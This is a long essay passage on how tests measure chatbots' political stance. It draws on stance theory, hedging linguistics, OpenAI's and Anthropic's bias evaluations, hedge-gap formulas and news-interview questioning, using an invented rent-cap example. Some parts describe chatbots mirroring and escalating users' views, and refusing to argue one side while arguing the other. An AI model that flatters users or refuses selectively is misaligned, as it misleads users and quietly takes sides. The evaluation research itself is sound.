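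Bhattacharya and colleagues make a more general case for basing stance detection on theory. They found 28 distinct uses of "stance" in 19 studies from linguistics, philosophy and other fields. They suggest that computer scientists also consider how certain people are, how much an issue matters to them and whether they see it as a moral one. They want stance-detection models to account for interaction too, including people's communication styles and social networks. These proposals support describing stance more fully than a single label does.

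But their main proposal is in tension with Du Bois's view. They argue that stance belongs fundamentally to the user, not the message, and that researchers study messages mostly because information about users is hard to get. They want language models to infer users' values and moral beliefs from their posts, and work out their stances from these. This may be a sensible way to predict how a social media user will react to a new policy, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may have no private attitude behind its messages.

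### Whether a language model has a stance to measure

The strongest objection to measuring a model's stance is that the model doesn't have one, because it has no beliefs and its answers depend too much on wording to express any. *Whose Side Are You On?* cites studies in which models' measured positions changed with the paraphrasing of the question, the answer format, the order of the labels, the persona in the prompt or the user's identity. Few people would say that a neighbour had a view on rent caps if he supported one when the "yes" box came first on a form and opposed it when the "no" box came first.

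Stance theorists can reply that a stance is something a speaker does. Du Bois denies that it is a "property of interior psyche". Suppose the neighbour says at a council meeting that a cap would ruin the city. He has publicly opposed the cap, even if he only wanted to please his brother-in-law and says the opposite a week later. His audience might call him unreliable, but they wouldn't say he had stayed neutral.

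This answers the point about beliefs, but the tester still has to consider why the answers change. If a reply becomes warmer toward the cap because the user likes the cap, the change is an act of alignment, and the tester should record it instead of averaging it out. If the reply changes because "agree" comes before "disagree" in a list, the change isn't a response to anyone's opinion, and the tester can treat it as noise. An average over a thousand prompts describes how often a system takes stances of a certain kind, but it is not a stance in Du Bois's sense.

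A stronger version of the objection is that producing the right words isn't always enough to perform an act. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots cannot really apologise. People apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. A chatbot produces the words because it echoes what people say, and the philosophers see reasons to doubt that it is the kind of linguistic or moral agent that can apologise.

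The comparison is awkward for stance theorists because Du Bois also makes responsibility part of taking a stance. "If you take it, you own it," he writes. According to Palander-Collin, another contributor to the volume, Tiina Keisanen, found that people in conversation seem to hold one another responsible for anything they say or even imply. A person who praised rent caps yesterday and mocks them today can expect someone to bring it up. A chatbot may have no record of yesterday's conversation, and it has no reputation among friends to protect.

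AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, defends the more generous view that being able to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent. If this is right, there is a good case that a chatbot can be the "social actor" that Du Bois's definition requires. But small children can converse without being fully answerable for what they say. So even if chatbots are social agents, it remains unclear who, if anyone, is committed to their words.

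### Who voices the words, who composes them and who is committed to them

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) points out that the words we speak are often not our own. He divides the speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position they express. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who speaks for a head of state in words a speechwriter wrote. The head of state is the principal and is socially responsible for the statement without having written or spoken any of it.

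These roles come from Goffman's broader idea of "footing". In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell writes that footing seems to cover an "almost bewildering range" of things, including stance and alignment. Sidnell still treats the three roles as its core.

*ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen, 2024), a Danish paper on ChatGPT and the roles of the sender, defines the author as a person or entity, but the principal as a person or group whose attitudes and intentions the message expresses. This difference matters for chatbots. A chatbot voices its reply, and the model behind it composes the words, with some help from the people who trained it and the user who wrote the prompt. It's much less clear that the model can be the principal.

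Often the principal is someone other than the chatbot, and readers can tell who. If the tenant has a chatbot write a letter to her councillor in favour of a cap and then signs it, she is committed to its claims. In the balanced summary, the principals are the supporters and opponents whose views it reports. This is a good reason not to call a chatbot biased merely because it writes a one-sided essay on request. Anthropic's paired prompts that ask for an argument therefore test whether the model ghostwrites equally well for both sides.

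The principal is hard to identify when the user didn't ask for an argument. If a chatbot volunteers the sarcastic reply, the tenant isn't the principal, and neither are opponents of the cap, since the reply doesn't quote them. The company that makes the chatbot is the obvious candidate because it trained the model and can change it, but it may never have considered rent caps. In that case, it would be responsible for the reply roughly as a manufacturer is responsible for a fault, without holding the opinion.

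Readers can also attribute a stance to the chatbot. The linguistic anthropologist Alexandra Jaffe wrote in a review of Englebretson's volume that stances can be "retroactively assigned across speaker turns". If the tenant tells her neighbours that the chatbot is against rent caps, they will treat it as having taken a side, even if philosophers conclude that it has no agency.

The reply to the objection therefore successfully defends testing, because a grader can judge how a text evaluates the cap, how committed it sounds and how it treats the user's opinion without deciding whether the model is an agent. The reply is less successful at defending the claim that the model takes stances in Du Bois's full sense, which requires someone to own them. This limitation matters most for positioning. Listeners can usually take "I'm not sure a cap would work" as a sign of doubt when a person says it,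 but when a chatbot says it, the grader knows only that the text sounds doubtful.

### OpenAI's test of October 2025

The user's opinion plays little part in most of the tests described so far. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that deliberately varies it. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each from five political slants. The topics come from American party platforms and cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting.

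The slants are charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. In OpenAI's example about the border, the neutral prompt asks what part the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal prompt asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative prompt says the country is being invaded and asks why "we" don't use the military.

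GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades the replies on five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. The right-hand column of this table matches them to Du Bois's three acts, which is an interpretation and not part of OpenAI's test.

| Axis | What the grader penalises | Closest act |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes | Alignment, away from the user |
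| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance | Alignment, toward the user |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Positioning |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one perspective or omitting others when the user hasn't asked for one side | Evaluation |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | No single act |

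For each reply, the grader lists the problems on every axis, scores them, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate what it considers objective and used them to check the grader's scores. The grading is strict enough that even these answers don't score 0.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30 per cent lower than these earlier models. GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as the earlier models' answers. All four models are more than a year old, so the scores are now more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a chatbot.

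The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias on charged ones. When they were biased, they mostly presented opinions as their own, covered the sides unevenly or escalated the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. Strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than any other prompts did, including charged conservative ones.

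The models may have sympathised with liberal users, but the overall score can't confirm this because it would rise whether a reply supported a liberal user or scolded them. Scolding is a less likely explanation, though, because invalidation was rare. The charged prompts may also differ in strength. In the border example, the liberal prompt includes an accusation of racism in the question itself, while the conservative prompt opens with a statement of alarm and then asks about a policy. A model may find it harder to answer the liberal question without either accepting or disputing the accusation. OpenAI could check this by having people from both parties rate how provocative the prompts are.

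OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses show any sign of political bias. Those responses include replies about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

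### The tenant's replies on OpenAI's axes

Unlike tests that grade a reply alone, OpenAI's test grades it together with the user's message. If the sarcastic reply goes to the tenant, the grader can mark it as invalidation because it ridicules her view. If it goes to her landlord, who has just complained about rent caps, the grader can mark it as escalation. The loaded question escalates the tenant's anger, and the balanced summary should pass.

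The one-sided hedge is more likely to go unpenalised. Personal political expression covers whether the model presents an opinion as its own, which is only part of positioning, and none of the axes specifically measures certainty. A perceptive grader could still penalise the hedge as asymmetric coverage.

OpenAI's rules also let a model mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. Du Bois would probably count this mirroring as alignment. Tone can convey agreement, as the two women's different ways of saying "yeah" did in his recording about Nicaragua, so a chatbot that matches each user's tone may be siding slightly with each of them. OpenAI may still be right to allow this, since a frightened user could easily take a flat reply as a dismissal.

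The overall score doesn't show some of these differences. A chatbot that flatters its users and one that lectures them could both score 0.1. OpenAI also analyses the axes separately, and those results are more informative for a stance theorist.

### Where refusals fit

A chatbot that refuses to discuss rent caps positions itself as unwilling or unqualified to speak, even though it doesn't say whether the caps are good or bad. It also disappoints a user who wanted an answer. The refusal can change the object of the stance from rent caps to the user's question. A tenant who is told "I can't discuss such a divisive topic" may feel judged for asking. How much a refusal favours one side depends mainly on whether the chatbot also refuses the other side. If it refuses to write the tenant's argument and then writes the landlord's, it has helped the landlord, even though it said nothing against the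 cap to the tenant.

Researchers handle refusals in several ways. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* puts them in a sixth category outside its five-point scale, and Bruinsma and colleagues excluded them when averaging the Swedish texts. OpenAI penalises each unjustified refusal, but it decides what counts as a justification using its own rules for how its models should behave.

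Amayuelas and colleagues have the grader rate how far each answer complies with the request, on five levels. They then compare the answers to opposing requests:

gap = non-compliance with the "con" request − non-compliance with the "pro" request

A positive gap means the model was less willing to argue against the position than for it. This is probably the best of these methods for detecting side-taking, because it covers partial refusals and shows which side they disadvantage. Unlike a "neutral" label, it also distinguishes a refusal from a balanced answer. But it wouldn't show whether a chatbot was rude when it refused both sides.

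### Which tests score which acts

The next table classifies the main tests by how directly they measure each of the three acts. "Directly" means testers score the act separately, and "indirectly" means the act can affect a score that also covers other things. As with OpenAI's axes, this classification is an interpretation.

| Test | Evaluation | Positioning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance detection with three labels | Directly | Not at all | Not at all |
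| Political Compass, as in Debevc and colleagues | Directly | Indirectly, through "strongly" | Not at all |
| Swedish writing tasks (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Directly | Not at all | Not at all |
| The Washington Post's short answers | Directly | Not at all | Not at all |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Indirectly | Indirectly | Not at all |
| Sentiment Consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Indirectly | Indirectly, through hedging | Not at all |
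| Neutral point and hedge gap (Amayuelas and colleagues) | Directly | Directly, but mixed with counterarguments | Not at all |
| Perceived slant (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | Indirectly | Indirectly | Not at all |
| Approval on both sides (Stray and colleagues) | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| *Whose Side Are You On?* | Directly | Not at all | Indirectly, through replies to politicians |
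| OpenAI's five axes | Directly | Directly for ownership of a view, not for certainty | Directly |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Stray and colleagues' participants had stated their own positions before they rated an answer, so their approval partly reflects how closely it matched those positions. But the answer wasn't addressed to them. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, readers' opinions affected how slanted an answer seemed, but the researchers studied which way it leaned, not how it treated an earlier speaker.

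OpenAI's test comes closest to covering all three acts, and its main gap is in measuring certainty. Amayuelas and colleagues come closest to filling that gap, but their hedging score combines opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty and caveats. An answer that confidently presents both sides could therefore get the same score as one that hesitantly presents a single side. A tester could add a narrower score for certainty to OpenAI's axes and collect answers to opposing requests, so that each act has at least one score of its own.

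Du Bois would probably accept separate scores but be wary of adding them up, because he regards the three acts as aspects of a single act. A chatbot might tell the tenant that she is right to be fed up and then give the balanced summary. A grader may then record perfect balance on the cap and a little escalation, while the tenant concludes that the chatbot supports the cap. Separate scores can help a developer find the sentence that gave her that impression, but only she or another reader in her position can say how strong the impression was.

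## Whether hedges take sides

In the one-sided hedge, the chatbot tells the tenant that "some campaigners suggest" a cap "might help certain tenants", then states without hedging that a cap leaves fewer flats to rent. A critic would say the chatbot opposes one side by casting doubt only on that side's claims. The chatbot's maker might reply that researchers know more about the supply of flats than about how long tenants stay, so a careful writer would hedge only the claim about helping tenants. On this view, an answer is neutral if its hedges accurately reflect the uncertainty.

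Testers have adopted both readings. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), graders flag "asymmetric hedging that favors one side" as a form of bias. Phan and colleagues also include uneven hedging in the list of techniques they give their grader. In *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models as sources of political information, the testers supply the evidence, and the same hedge can pass or fail depending on whether that evidence is conclusive.

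### What hedges do

In 1972, the linguist George Lakoff described hedges as words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the research, gives the example that people can call a penguin "sort of a bird", but calling a raven that would sound absurd.

In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied how doctors in a children's intensive-care unit talked to one another. They divided hedges into approximators and shields. An approximator makes the content vaguer, as in "His feet were sort of blue." A shield leaves the content unchanged but weakens the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue."

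The one-sided hedge contains an approximator and two shields. "Certain tenants" is an approximator because it narrows the claim to fewer people, and a writer can be completely sure of that narrower claim. "Might" is a shield, and so is "some campaigners suggest", which attributes the claim to somebody else. A tester who counts all three as doubt may penalise a chatbot for being precise. But the linguist Skelton objected in 1988 that the distinction is easier to draw in theory than in conversation. A tenant could easily take "certain tenants" as dismissive.

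Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing, argues that writers hedge either because they are unsure or because readers might react badly to a blunt claim. He pairs hedges with boosters, words such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly" that express certainty and leave readers less room to disagree. A chatbot that never hedges can still favour one side by adding "clearly" to that side's claims, and a tester who counts only hedges will miss this.

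Hedges can also be a response to the other speaker. Kärkkäinen (2003), in *Epistemic Stance in English Conversation*, argues that people show how committed they are to a claim through interaction. She later studied "I guess" in a chapter that Palander-Collin summarises. Speakers use "I guess" when they are working something out, often from what somebody has just said, and can use it to invite others to take a stance. The phrase has no single clear meaning on its own. If a chatbot answered the tenant with "I guess a cap would help," she might think it was starting to agree with her, but a hedge counter would record doubt about the cap.

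*A study of dialogic expansion and contraction in spoken discourse* (Põldvere, Fuoli and Paradis, 2016) found that "I think" and "I believe" can also either leave room for other opinions or shut them out, depending on the speakers' relative status, the intonation and the words nearby. One of its examples, "We firmly believe deepwater drilling can be done safely," leaves little room for debate. For this reason, researchers can't agree on a fixed list of hedges. The Viadrina survey concludes that no word is a hedge by nature, and mentions a linguist who found hedges in every part of speech, including the article in "one solution is".

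A hedge may even help the side whose claims it qualifies. Scientists hedge a lot, so a cautious argument can look more scientific. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) wanted to know whether supporters or opponents of genetically modified crops sounded more scientific in this respect. They did not compare the two sides, because the software they had trained to find hedges in biology papers and Wikipedia articles was unreliable on texts about modified crops. In a small sample that they labelled by hand, 28 per cent of newspaper sentences expressed uncertainty, compared with 20 per cent of sentences from scientific abstracts. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that texts with more hedges are more scientific.

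### When Wikipedia's editors add doubt and when they remove it

The strength of the evidence can help a tester decide how to read a hedge. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky examined edits that Wikipedia volunteers had made to remove bias from disputed articles in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013). In a sample of 100 edits, 57 dealt with openly slanted wording, such as "McMansions" for large homes. The other 43 dealt with epistemological bias, their term for wording that subtly makes a claim seem more or less believable.

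Hedges are one source of this bias, and factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows them is true, are another. For example, an article on meditation said "research revealed that" the technique produces a unique state, and an editor changed "revealed" to "indicated". Reporting verbs such as "claimed" can have a similar effect.

Some edits weakened a claim and others strengthened one. One editor added "may" to a prediction about medical innovation, and another deleted "possibly" from a claim about living standards in the countryside. One replaced "pointed out" with "said" in a sentence about a conspiracy theory, while another inserted "points out" before the statement that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice. Recasens and colleagues explain that a factive verb is unbiased if reliable sources accept the claim and biased if only one side does. The same reasoning applies to hedges,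 because casting doubt on a claim favours the people who deny it if the claim is established, but not if it is unproven.

Only four of the 100 edits concerned hedges in the narrow sense, while 11 concerned reporting verbs. A tester should therefore look beyond "may" and "perhaps". The sentence "Tenants' groups claim that a cap keeps people in their homes, but landlords point out that it leaves fewer flats to rent" contains neither word but casts doubt on the tenants' groups alone. Software often misses such wording. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system in which several models debate whether a news article is biased. The system's developers examined 100 biased articles that it had labelled unbiased, and attributed 22 of the errors to subtle framing of this kind.

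### Calculating a hedge gap

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for the case for a rent cap and then, in a new conversation, for the case against it. Here are two invented answers of equal length, with four claims each.

- For: "A cap keeps rents lower for the tenants it covers. It may let them stay in their homes for longer. It could keep their children in the same schools. Perhaps it improves their health."
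- Against: "A cap leads owners to sell. It leaves fewer flats to rent. It discourages repairs. It may push up rents in nearby towns."

The first answer has three hedges ("may", "could" and "perhaps") and the second has one. The hedge gap is the difference in hedges per claim:

hedge gap = 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5

The chatbot seems less committed to the case for the cap. But the tester also needs to know how good the evidence is, so a panel of researchers grades the evidence for each claim as strong or weak without seeing the chatbot's wording. The table shows two hypothetical sets of grades.

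| Claim | Hedges | If the two cases are equally strong | If the case for the cap is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: lower rents | 0 | Strong | Strong |
| For: longer stays | 1 | Strong | Weak |
| For: same schools | 1 | Weak | Weak |
| For: better health | 1 | Weak | Weak |
| Against: owners sell | 0 | Strong | Strong |
| Against: fewer flats | 0 | Strong | Strong |
| Against: fewer repairs | 0 | Weak | Strong |
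| Against: higher rents nearby | 1 | Weak | Weak |

The tester can now compare strong claims with strong claims and weak claims with weak ones, then average the two differences:

matched gap = ½ × [(strong claims for − strong claims against) + (weak claims for − weak claims against)]

Each term is the number of hedges per claim in that group. If the two cases are equally strong, the matched gap is ½ × [(0.5 − 0) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5. The evidence explains none of the difference in hedging, so the chatbot has taken a side against the cap. If the case for the cap is weaker, the matched gap is ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0. The same two answers are then neutral, because the chatbot has hedged every weak claim once and no strong claim, whichever side the claim helps.

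Only the gap that remains after matching claims for strength of evidence therefore counts as side-taking. Matching can also widen a gap. If the evidence were strong for every claim in favour of the cap except the one about health, and weak for every claim against it except the one about owners selling, the matched gap would rise to 0.67.

A chatbot that hedges every claim once has a matched gap of zero, but it hides any difference in the evidence, which helps the side with less evidence. A chatbot can also favor one side by leaving out the best argument for the cap, even if it hedges the remaining ones honestly. To catch this, a tester has to check which claims the chatbot chose as well as how it worded them.

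Testers need to treat claims about values separately, because no study can show that tenants deserve security or that owners should be free to set their own prices. They can compare the AI's hedges on the two claims directly and count any consistent difference as taking sides.

The most serious difficulty is that people who disagree about rent caps often disagree about the evidence too. A panel of one side's economists could make a slanted answer look neutral. A tester can reduce this risk by recruiting graders from both sides and using only the claims they grade the same way, but this excludes the claims that people argue about most.

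### Hedging in essays by GPT-4 and by students

Applying the rule to real models requires knowing whether their hedges match the evidence. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, but none compares the two sides of a dispute.

Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT on the same topics, including fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the European Union. They used ChatGPT 4.0, a 2023 version, so their results describe a model several generations old. They searched the essays for words and phrases on Hyland's list of stance markers and checked each use by hand.

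Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT used 7.46 hedges per 1,000 words, while students used 21.25. ChatGPT also used fewer boosters (3.05, compared with 9.88). It wrote "I" once in about 73,000 words, while the students wrote it 243 times. They conclude that ChatGPT made more unequivocal assertions, but it marked both uncertainty and certainty less often, and its ratio of hedges to boosters was close to the students' (2.4 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1).

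The word "would" accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges. In an essay about banning boxing, a student who writes that people "would" lose their jobs may be describing a hypothetical future rather than hedging. Without "would", the students still hedge much more than ChatGPT, at about 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 7.2. Some of this difference is probably due to ChatGPT's prompt, which was to write as an expert in a persuasive style.

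Jiang and Hyland count "think" and "believe" as boosters and "feel" as a hedge, although many linguists would call all three hedges. Two testers using different word lists could therefore find different hedge gaps in the same answers.

### Hesitancy that isn't tied to evidence

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) asked whether the force of a text's rhetoric matches its evidence. The study covers 225 argumentative texts in English, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

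Bakhshi separates genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy". Genuine markers, such as "might", tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of likelihood. Performed hesitancy only sounds uncertain. The study combines these with a count of rhetorical devices, such as lists of three and rhetorical questions, in a single score:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

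All three quantities are rates per sentence. The score is high when a text combines elaborate rhetoric with hesitancy that has no basis in evidence. It averaged 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models.

The models produced 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice the rate of either human group. The models' rate of genuine markers was 0.242, between the experts' 0.283 and the non-experts' 0.182. The models left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their texts, compared with under 3 per cent for the experts.

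If much of a model's hedging is a habit of style, a tester can't assume that a hedge reflects the evidence. This weakens the maker's defence of one-sided hedging, but it doesn't prove the critic right, since a habit that affects both sides equally wouldn't make the model hedge one side more than the other.

The instructions may have caused some of the hesitancy. Bakhshi told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi suspects that this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have led the models to perform some. A language model did the labelling, and nobody checked its reliability against human readers. The labels depend on wording alone, so "some studies suggest" can be labelled genuine whether or not any such studies exist.

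Jiang and Hyland found too little hedging, and Bakhshi found too much of one kind. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, lists and human writers. One study also asked for persuasion and the other for honesty about uncertainty, so a tester comparing hedging on two sides should use the same instructions for both.

### "What do experts believe?" and "What do you believe?"

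In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) gave eight models 104 questions and asked each one with five different introductions. The questions ranged from textbook facts to policy disputes and matters of taste. One introduction asked what mainstream experts generally hold. Another addressed the model as "an agent with your own views" and asked for its personal position. The models had to answer in 80 to 150 words of plain prose.

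Two grader models read each sentence and decided whether it stated facts or other people's views, expressed the speaker's own stance, or did neither. A sentence counted as stance only if both graders said so, and a hedged opinion such as "I would argue" could count. The main measure is the share of stance among the sentences that say anything of substance:

stance density = stance sentences / (stance sentences + reporting sentences)

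All eight models expressed more stance when asked for their own view than when asked for the experts'. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model. Models expressed about as little stance when asked to describe the range of existing opinions as when asked for the experts' view.

The question was the same each time, and so was the evidence on it, but the models' commitment still changed, sometimes enormously. This suggests that a model's lack of commitment may come from the way the user asked. The change doesn't make the experts' version dishonest, because reporting and committing are different tasks.

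When the introduction was neutral ("what is your take?"), most models used almost no phrases like "I think", yet 27 to 48 per cent of their substantive sentences expressed a stance. A tester who searched only for first-person phrases would have called these answers free of opinion.

Liu and Ren didn't check their graders against human readers, and they sampled each answer only once. They also haven't published separate results for each kind of question, which would show whether the models commit themselves more on textbook facts than on disputed claims. A tester needs to know something close to this before interpreting a hedge gap.

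### Why counting viewpoints can't replace counting hedges

Checking whether an answer mentions the other side may not avoid these problems. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the published materials for its paired-prompt test, has a grader score each answer for opposing perspectives from 1 to 5. A 1 is a clear argument, presented confidently and completely, and a 5 is an answer hedged so heavily that its position is hard to make out. This score, like the one Amayuelas and colleagues used to measure the hedge gap, mixes counterarguments with expressions of doubt.

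Suppose the tenant asks for the case for a cap and gets one of these two invented answers.

- "A cap keeps tenants in their homes. Owners reply that it leaves fewer flats to rent, and some of them will sell. The city can build more flats to make up the loss."
- "One could perhaps argue that a cap might help some tenants, although this is far from certain."

The first answer includes the owners' view and still argues firmly for the cap. The second includes no opposing argument but argues so reluctantly that it hardly makes a case. Both could score around 3. If the tester only counts viewpoints, the first answer has one opposing view and the second has none, so the second looks as one-sided as a confident speech for the cap. She can't tell from either number which answer came from a chatbot that was unwilling to argue her side.

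An answer can include both sides and still assert one more firmly. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured how much emphasis eight models gave each argument on 28 contested topics, in answers of six lengths. Its measures include how many arguments each side gets, which come first, how much detail they receive and how firmly the model asserts them. Every model leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions in its choice, ordering and elaboration of arguments. Differences in firmness mostly favored the same sides. This agreement is a stronger sign of side-taking than a difference in hedging alone, though some of the arguments may also have had better evidence.

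### An experiment to separate evidence from opposition

A tester can find out why a model hedges one side more by swapping the evidence between the sides. Part of this design comes from *Polistemics*, whose testers control what evidence the model sees. The tester invents a policy, such as a licence for landlords in a fictional town, and writes two dossiers about it. In the first, a large, replicated study finds that the licence reduces the number of flats, and one small survey finds that it helps tenants stay in their homes. The second dossier swaps the two findings. The model then uses each dossier to write one case for the licence and one against it.

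If the model hedges because evidence is weak, its hedges will follow the small survey from one side to the other. If it hedges because it is unfavourable to the licence, they will stay with the case for the licence. A model may do some of each, and the two hedge gaps show how much:

g₁ = s + e and g₂ = s − e, so s = (g₁ + g₂)/2 and e = (g₁ − g₂)/2

Here g₁ is the gap when the evidence for the licence is weaker, and g₂ is the gap when the evidence against it is weaker. e is the part of the gap that depends on the evidence, and s is the part that consistently favours one side. If g₁ is 0.7 and g₂ is −0.1, then e is 0.4 and s is 0.3. A model with these values responds to evidence, but it also adds about one extra hedge to every three claims for the licence, whatever the studies found.

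The policy has to be invented because a model's training data may include real studies of rent caps, which would give it good reason to hedge claims from a dossier that contradicts them. The tester would then mistake those hedges for opposition to the policy. Even an invented licence resembles real ones, so the tester should also swap which group supports it. In half of the trials a tenants' union proposes the licence and a landlords' association opposes it, and in the other half they trade positions. If the model hedges the tenants' union's claims more in both halves, its training data on licences can't explain the difference.

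## Whether questions and sarcasm take sides

A hedge qualifies a claim, so a grader can find the claim and ask how strong the evidence for it is. Two of the four replies to the tenant convey a position without asserting it as a claim that a grader could assess. The loaded question is how many more families have to leave before the council stands up to the landlords, and the sarcastic reply is that nothing gets new flats built like telling builders what they may charge. The chatbot's maker can deny that it took a position by saying that the reply was only a question or only a joke.

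Broadcast journalists have long experience with such denials, because they have to ask politicians hostile questions without appearing to hold a view. Researchers who study news interviews have described in some detail how journalists do this and when they fail.

### Questions that make claims

A question can presuppose something, which means taking it for granted. The usual test for a presupposition is to negate a sentence and check what it still implies. "The council has stopped ignoring tenants" and "The council hasn't stopped ignoring tenants" both imply that the council used to ignore them. The question "Has the council stopped ignoring tenants?" presupposes the same thing, so anyone who answers yes or no has accepted it. Similarly, any direct answer to "How many more families have to leave before the council stands up to the landlords?", even "none", accepts that some families have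 already had to leave and that the council has yet to stand up to the landlords.

Clayman (2007), in *Questions in Broadcast Journalism*, describes how awkward a question with a built-in assumption can be for a public figure. In 1979 a BBC interviewer asked Arthur Scargill, of the British mineworkers' union, what the difference was between "your marxism" and an opponent's communism. Describing a difference would have meant accepting the label, and ignoring the question might have seemed evasive. Scargill replied that the difference was that the press called him a Marxist and he had never called himself one, so his correction sounded like an answer. A tenant talking to a chatbot is under less pressure, because nobody is watching and she can ignore the question. But she may also be less alert than Scargill, and if she types "At least ten on my street", she has gone along with everything the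 question assumed.

A negative question such as "Isn't a cap the fairest answer?" leans heavily toward yes, though it doesn't presuppose that a cap is fair, since the tenant can say no. Heritage (2002), in *The limits of questioning*, found that news interviewers regularly use this form to make an assertion, and that their guests treat it as an assertion. Clayman gives an example from a 1997 press conference, where a reporter asked Bill Clinton about his campaign's fundraising: "Didn't you put the Vice President" and others "in a very vulnerable position"? Clinton said, "I disagree with that," which treats the question as a claim, because people can't disagree with a request for information.

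A tag question is a statement with a short question attached, such as "A cap would be fairer, wouldn't it?" Heritage found that guests in news interviews contested negative questions as assertions, but not statements with negative tags, even though the tagged statements look more opinionated because they contain the whole claim. The tag may soften the claim by openly asking the listener to confirm it. The linguist Dwight Bolinger had argued in 1957 that the two forms are equivalent. Woods and Roeper (2023), in *Children’s acquisition of English “high” negation*, also conclude, from children's speech and adults' judgements, that the forms have different structures despite their similar meanings. A tester who ranked how opinionated questions are by how much of the claim they spell out would therefore get the order wrong, at least for news interviews.

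Other forms of question are closer to accusations. "Why did you sign the policy?" asks for a reason, but "How could you sign it?" implies that no good reason exists. In 1988 the CBS journalist Dan Rather asked Vice President George Bush how he could sign on to selling arms to Iran. As Bush began to reply, Rather added, "And the question is", and asked something else. Clayman points out that this recast the accusation as an introduction to the next question. A chatbot that asks "How can a city let this go on?" is likewise criticizing the city rather than requesting an explanation.

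People also use these forms outside the studio. Keisanen's *Patterns of stance taking* (2006) treats negative questions and tag questions in American conversation as ways of taking a stance, and Keisanen's chapter in Englebretson's volume is about challenging the previous speaker. A chatbot's question can also challenge the user, depending on what the user has just said. Suppose a student with no view asks about rent caps and the chatbot replies, "Wouldn't owners just sell?" The reply evaluates the cap. If the user is instead a tenant who has just said that the city needs a cap, the reply also implies that she has overlooked something.

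### How interviewers keep up a neutral appearance

Clayman calls the interviewers' posture "neutralistic", meaning formally neutral. He thinks absolute neutrality is unattainable and accepts that the posture may be a façade. Interviewers mostly stick to asking questions. They even avoid saying "okay" or "right" after an answer, because listeners could take these as support. When interviewers do make a contentious statement, they usually attribute it to someone else.

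Journalists can be precise about which claims they present as their own. In a 1985 interview with the Republican Senate leader Bob Dole, a journalist stated outright that President Reagan had won a landslide, which was a matter of record. But he used "It is said" to introduce the claim that Reagan's programmes were in trouble, and he attributed the idea that Congress needed better leadership to "some people at the White House". In another interview that year, a journalist began a challenge with "But isn't this", broke off, and started again with what "critics" on the conservative side had argued. He apparently noticed that the negative question would commit him to an opinion.

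A chatbot follows the same practice when it states facts plainly and attributes opinions, as the balanced summary does for both sides. But attribution leaves the speaker free to choose whom to quote. In 1989 a BBC journalist reminded Margaret Thatcher that she had promised to join Europe's exchange rate mechanism when the time was right. He added that "people are saying" this meant never, and asked for her conditions. Because he had already quoted her stock answer and an unflattering reading of it, she could hardly give that answer again. A chatbot that writes "Many people would ask whether landlords need any more protection" can likewise claim to be reporting other people's views.

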